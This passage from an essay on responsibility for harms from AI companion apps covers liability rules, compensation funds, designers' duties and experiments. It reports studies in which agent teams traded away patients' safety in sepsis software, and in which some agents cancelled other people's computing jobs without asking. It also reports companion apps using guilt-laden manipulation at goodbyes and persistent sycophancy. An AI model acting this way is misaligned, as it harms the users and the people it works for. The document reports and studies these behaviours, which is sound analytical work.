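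The comparison of an AI system to an employee is weaker than Yao's conclusion. Employers normally pay for harm that employees cause at work, but not when an employee goes off on what lawyers call a frolic. Yao treats the user as the employer, so the frolic excuses the user. But a company could also claim to be the employer, since it too set the system to work, and the doctrine would then excuse the company. In Yao's account, product liability makes the developer pay, and it would do so without the comparison.

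The framework also fits the man's case less well than Yao's own companion case. He wanted company, and every reply gave him some. No reply went beyond the app's permissions or crossed an obvious boundary, so a court following these steps might find that the conversation went exactly as he wished. The court could treat the reply about the dinner as advice he followed, but the app hid no uncertainty when it agreed that an evening in sounded restful. The log would not show that his friends had stopped calling or why the developer trained the model on ratings.

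Yao notes that the company most likely to be liable usually controls the log. If records are missing or selective, Yao would let courts infer that the product was defective, or make the company prove that it was not. Bankruptcy complicates this further, because creditors want to sell the logs. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI's data. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Deleting the logs would protect those users' privacy but could destroy evidence that some of them need.

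*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes drawing a graph of the causal links among developers, companies that fine-tune models, deployers, users and AI systems. Features of the system then serve as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals are treated as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care its makers took. The graph could include events from before the conversation, such as the decision to train on ratings, which the man's chat log leaves out. But the graph is meant to trace culpability, so it offers little help if everyone took reasonable care.

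### Strict liability, insurance and funds

Some scholars would not require proof of fault. Under a broad form of strict liability, the deployer would pay for any harm its app caused, even if no one could have designed the app better. The deployer would then have a reason to look for improvements that no court had thought to demand. But it might also withdraw an app that did more good than harm, because it would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit to other users. The man would still have to prove that the app caused his isolation.

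Compulsory insurance protects the user when a defendant cannot pay. If the deployer in the numerical example had been insured for its $300,000 share, the user would have collected the full $800,000 even under several liability. Yao points out that insurance settles who pays, but not who is responsible. A company with cheap cover may also become careless, unless the insurer charges less for safer designs. Companion apps are also difficult to insure because a single change to a model can affect every user at once, so the claims would arrive together, whereas house fires in different towns are mostly independent.

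A compensation fund pays people who meet its conditions without anyone having to identify a culprit. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. A levy on companion apps could finance a similar fund. The fund would need a way to decide whose isolation qualifies, and a flat levy would give companies no reason to change their designs.

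| Rule | What the injured person must show | Account of responsibility it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused the harm | Blame for what a person or group agent could foresee and control |
| Design defect | A flaw in the product's design caused the harm | Responsibility for the interaction structure |
| Broad strict liability | The product caused the harm | Floridi's responsibility without fault |
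| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying rule requires | None of its own, since it only secures payment |
| Compensation fund | The harm meets the fund's conditions | Young's shared responsibility of those who take part in a structure |

A fund only partly fits Young's view. She wanted people to change an unjust structure, and companies could pay into a fund for decades without changing it. A levy that rose with the number of users whose hours of use climbed steeply would be closer to her aim.

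These rules can also work together. A court could apply negligence or design-defect law when the evidence is good, and compulsory insurance could guarantee payment. A fund could cover people whose deployer had disappeared or whose harm nobody could trace. Yao similarly leaves it to strict liability, insurance and funds to cover cases in which the liable party cannot pay.

### Harms that no individual can prove

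Causation is the hardest requirement to meet when a harm is visible only across a population. In the earlier invented example, a memory feature causes 500 of an app's five million users to withdraw from friends. Suppose another 2,000 users would have withdrawn anyway, and nothing distinguishes the two groups. The chance that the feature caused any one of these 2,500 people to withdraw is 500 ÷ 2,500, or 20%. A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 2,500 would lose. If each person's loss is $100,000, the company would pay nothing for the $50 million of harm it caused.

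The rule can also make the company pay too much. If the feature caused 3,000 withdrawals on top of the 2,000, there would be a 60% chance that it caused any one person's withdrawal. All 5,000 people could win, and the company would pay $500 million for $300 million of harm. Paying each person in proportion to the probability would give the right total in both cases. In the first case, each of the 2,500 people would receive $20,000. Courts rarely award damages this way, but a fund could.

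Individual evidence may help some claimants. If a man has a log of the app repeatedly agreeing with him about refusing invitations, his own chance may be well above 20%. People harmed by a mistrust spiral are unlikely to have such evidence, because their harm consists of messages they never wrote. The man's friends would have no claim, because courts do not compensate people for losing a friend in this way.

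A state can sometimes sue a company without proving which residents it harmed. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's consumer protection law. Such penalties normally go to the state and not to the people affected, but they can be large enough to make a company change its product. To bring such a case over companion apps, a state would need to compare users' social lives with those of similar people who never installed one. A court can order the deployer to hand over its usage records, which would provide the users' side of that comparison.

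## Tests of changed designs: what designers owe

Courts and compensation funds act after a loss. A duty to change a harmful interaction structure can begin earlier and need not depend on anyone's fault. Suppose customers keep tripping on a shop's front step, even though the builder followed every building rule. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first fall. But once the shopkeeper has watched three people trip and knows that a strip of bright paint would prevent most of the falls, she ought to paint the step. A neighbour who also sees the falls owes her at most a warning, because the step isn't his.

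The shopkeeper has a duty because she can see the pattern and can change what produces it without an unreasonable burden. A company counts as seeing a pattern if it would find it in records it already holds. The burden must include what users would lose, because a company could end every dependency spiral by closing its app. Power was only one of Young's four grounds for dividing a shared responsibility, but here it helps create the duty. The deployer in the companion case meets these conditions for the memory feature, and the developer meets them for training on ratings, provided somebody tells it what happens to users.

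The argument holds only if the change would work. The shopkeeper can see whether people still trip, but a deployer that doesn't know whether a different memory feature would help has to test one first.

### Freedom, privacy and displaced harm

Some people want to be attached to a chatbot, and a company that redesigns it for their own good overrides their choice. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users named specific gaps in their human relationships that a companion could fill, and users described chatbots as supplements to other people. Many people also prefer an agreeable chatbot after trying others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people chatted briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of the same model, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one when asked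 which they would most like to keep talking to. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

That preference deserves some weight, but each chat lasted only three turns, so nobody could judge the effect of using the chatbot for months. Some changes also leave users freer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt appeals, and these replies increased engagement. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. If designers remove guilt appeals from goodbyes, users who want to stay still can. The objection about users' freedom is much stronger against making every companion colder.

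The privacy objection is that a company can detect a spiral only by watching people for a long time. Detection will also produce mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 correctly and 9,985 by mistake.

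OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a limited form of monitoring. A model writes short notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. They cover suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, but not isolation.

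A company can detect a dependency spiral with less intrusion than this. The usage records show how many hours the man spends on the app, and the app could show him those hours without any employee seeing them. A belief spiral is harder to detect privately because the evidence is in what he writes. The objection therefore limits how a company may look for harm, but it is not a general excuse for not looking.

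A fix can also move the harm somewhere else. Some policies require chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes an opinion paper arguing, without experimental evidence, that such reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. The researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them, according to Michigan State University (2026).

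The evidence about sudden changes is more direct. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study in which Replika users reported intense loss when the company abruptly altered or ended their companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) proposes a framework for assessing the risks of such disruptions. A deployer that finds it has made people dependent on a feature should therefore warn them before removing it, phase it out gradually, and follow up with those who leave, because some may move to a more manipulative app.

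### The same agents in a different structure

With AI agents, researchers can keep every participant the same and change only how they work together, which is nearly impossible with people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight coders. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

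The instructions were to produce software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even if it discharged the other 73 patients, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the cost limit.

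Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in a team on one task, will behave well in a team on another task.

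Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, by which they mean a pattern of behaviour, not Naumov and Tao's formal concept. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the software and were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the adjusted result is weaker evidence than the gap itself. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender.

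They then changed the team's structure in several ways.

| Change to the sepsis team | Gain in share of cases caught, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Both the specification and the lead | 31.8 |

The lead could edit any file, so one agent had both the job of finding problems and the power to fix them. Naming a lead worked unevenly across models, and only the combination was reliable. Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety closed the gap. The agents did not restrain one another in the way Floridi hoped people would when they all answer for an outcome. All of them ran on Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

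The agents in that experiment shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person, in 77 scenarios where people competed for something limited. In one setting, researchers shared a budget for overnight computing. When each researcher had their own Claude Opus 5 agent and the agents could message one another, the agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. Larger groups often did worse because fewer agents acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

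Separate agents did worse than a single one in every setting, but the remedy depended on what had gone wrong.

| Setting | Main problem | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared computing budget | Few agents acted, and nobody set priorities | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Clinic appointments | Agents offered urgent patients later dates or other services | Stricter booking instructions |
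| Group orders and trips | Agents paid before reading one another's messages | A block on payment until the agent had read them |

In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Using a lead agent did not always help much. When the researchers reran group orders that had previously failed, 45.5% succeeded with no changes and 47.4% succeeded when only a lead could pay. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

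A higher group score can also hide harm to individuals. In the computing setting, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Groups where this happened usually scored higher than the others.

Both experiments show that changing the structure of an interaction can change the outcome even when the models stay the same. This supports the idea that harm can come from that structure, but it doesn't show that a man and his companion app would respond the same way. The agents had definite tasks and scores, and the researchers could give them new instructions, whereas nobody can appoint a lead over the man and his friends.

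The results apply more directly to the companies, especially if AI agents do much of their work. If one team trains the model, another builds the memory feature and a third runs the safety filter, each can do its job well while nobody tests a conversation that lasts six months.

### Changed chatbots and their users

Most tests of safer chatbots measure what the chatbot writes rather than what happens to the people who use it, though the designers' duty is ultimately about what happens to those people.

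Ibrahim and colleagues measured effects on people in a three-week trial. The 1,364 American participants either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no study chatbot. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They also came closer to treating the AI and their friends and family as equally good sources of advice, but they did not spend less time with other people. A less agreeable app might therefore have helped the man enjoy his friends' company a little more, but this trial provides no evidence that he would have seen them more often.

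The neutral version needed no retraining. A second request to a language model removed approving phrases from each reply before the user saw it. A deployer could do this on its own but would have to pay for the extra computing.

There is better evidence for long breaks than for break reminders. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, people who gave up AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after the break ended. The benefit during the break was larger for people who had held ChatGPT accounts longer. But the researchers blocked AI websites in participants' browsers and offered them $80 to comply, which is very different from showing a message that suggests a pause. OpenAI added such messages to ChatGPT in 2025, but its announcement includes no figures on their effect.

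Limits on memory look promising in simulations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems raised rates of sycophancy by up to 40% compared with giving the model the earlier conversation itself, probably because the systems saved snippets of what users had written and lost the corrections around them. In the companion case, such a system might save the man's claim that his friends talk behind his back, but not the reply that asked how he knew. Three small changes to a memory system reduced sycophancy substantially without making it worse at recalling facts. The conversations were artificial, though, and Kirk and colleagues' trial with real users detected no harm from memory. For now, the results support changing what an app remembers more than removing its memory.

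The best-known figure for crisis responses comes from OpenAI, which announced in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This was the company's estimate of how often replies fell short of its own guidelines, compared with the version it had released in August. The 80% figure was for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, of 39% to 52%. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report whether users were better off.

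In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. But outside tests support the claim that the models improved. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, researchers held 20-turn conversations through the ChatGPT app, with another model playing the user. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was about three times as frequent and severe as GPT-5's. Both models referred the user to outside help at similar rates, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply.

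That study also shows how quickly a test can go out of date. When researchers accessed GPT-5 directly in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

In 2026 the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were still too willing to help with requests such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some of these replies also urged the user to seek support, so a test that counted only referrals would score them as successes.

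Other tests found a similar weakness with less obvious signs of danger. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested models in role plays written by clinicians and found that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that every model they tested handled indirect signals poorly and relied on formulaic replies. A man who keeps turning down dinners gives an even weaker signal than these.

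### Duties for developers and deployers

These results support five duties, which the two companies can divide according to what each controls.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test whole conversations over weeks | Test each model on long conversations, including ones that have already gone wrong | Test the finished app with its memory switched on, using volunteers |
| Keep logs that others can examine | Record model versions and changes to training | Record settings, memory changes and, for a limited time, conversations |
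| Name an owner for each known spiral | Give someone the power to delay a model | Give someone the power to change the memory feature and filters |
| Publish rates | Report failures for each version, along with the test | Report how many users show signs of each spiral |
| Provide ways out | Train the model to accept a goodbye | Show users their hours, let them delete memories and warn them before ending a companion |

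Testing the finished app matters because it can behave differently from the underlying model. Simulated users can reveal bad replies cheaply, but only a trial with volunteers can show whether people spend less time with their friends. A small deployer that can't afford a trial could share one with other companies or offer the new feature to a small group first.

Logs can serve as evidence in court, but their main purpose here is to help engineers find and fix problems. Companies can delete most conversations fairly soon and keep the record of settings and versions for years, since that record contains much less private information.

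Naming an owner has the most direct experimental support, though the experiments tested AI agents, not company staff. The owner needs a written standard to apply and the authority to change the product. Owners of different spirals will sometimes disagree. For example, the owner for belief spirals may want the app to intervene more often, while the owner for mistrust spirals may want it to intervene less. The company has to decide in advance who settles such disputes.

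Published rates should come with the number of users and the method behind them. OpenAI's 0.15% rate for emotional attachment would amount to 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Raicu cites. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Northeastern University reports that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had 81% failure rates on sensitive mental health questions, whereas OpenAI's updated GPT-5 scored 91% or more on difficult mental health conversations in the company's own automated tests.

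A company that publishes honest rates may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Requiring every company to publish its rates would reduce that disadvantage. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislature, recommends laws that require transparency and allow independent oversight. It also recommends regulating design features instead of content and setting defaults that protect privacy.

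### Where repair stalls between companies

Dividing the duties works only if the companies can act on what they learn from each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the models, data, computing and apps behind an AI product. It distinguishes four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces the risk before it occurs.

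In the companion case, the deployer could offer recourse on its own by switching off the memory feature when the man asked. Repair is harder if the problem lies in the model's tendency to agree, because the deployer may have no access to the model's training. It may also struggle to prove where the fault lies. Hopkins and colleagues point out that different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output, so the deployer can't tell from a bad reply which part of the supply chain produced it. AI supply chains also lack the separable parts that let an ordinary manufacturer isolate a faulty component.

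Even with proof, the deployer may have little leverage. A few large companies dominate the market for the most advanced models, and apps built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. If a small deployer complains that a model is too agreeable, it may be told to adjust its own settings, and the developer may never hear about the problem.

The same boundary can also hold up reparation. If the deployer cannot pay, the man has to find out which company trained the model and show what it contributed, but neither company has given him the records he needs to do this.

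Hopkins and colleagues stress that people build these supply chains and can design them differently. A contract could require the deployer to regularly send the developer counts of suspected spirals, but not the conversations. The developer would have to investigate by a fixed date and announce changes to the model in advance. The deployer could keep using the old version while it tested the new one in its own app. The contract could also require both companies to insure against claims from users.

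A deployer that adapts an openly released model can retrain it without the developer's help, so most of the developer's duties pass to the deployer.
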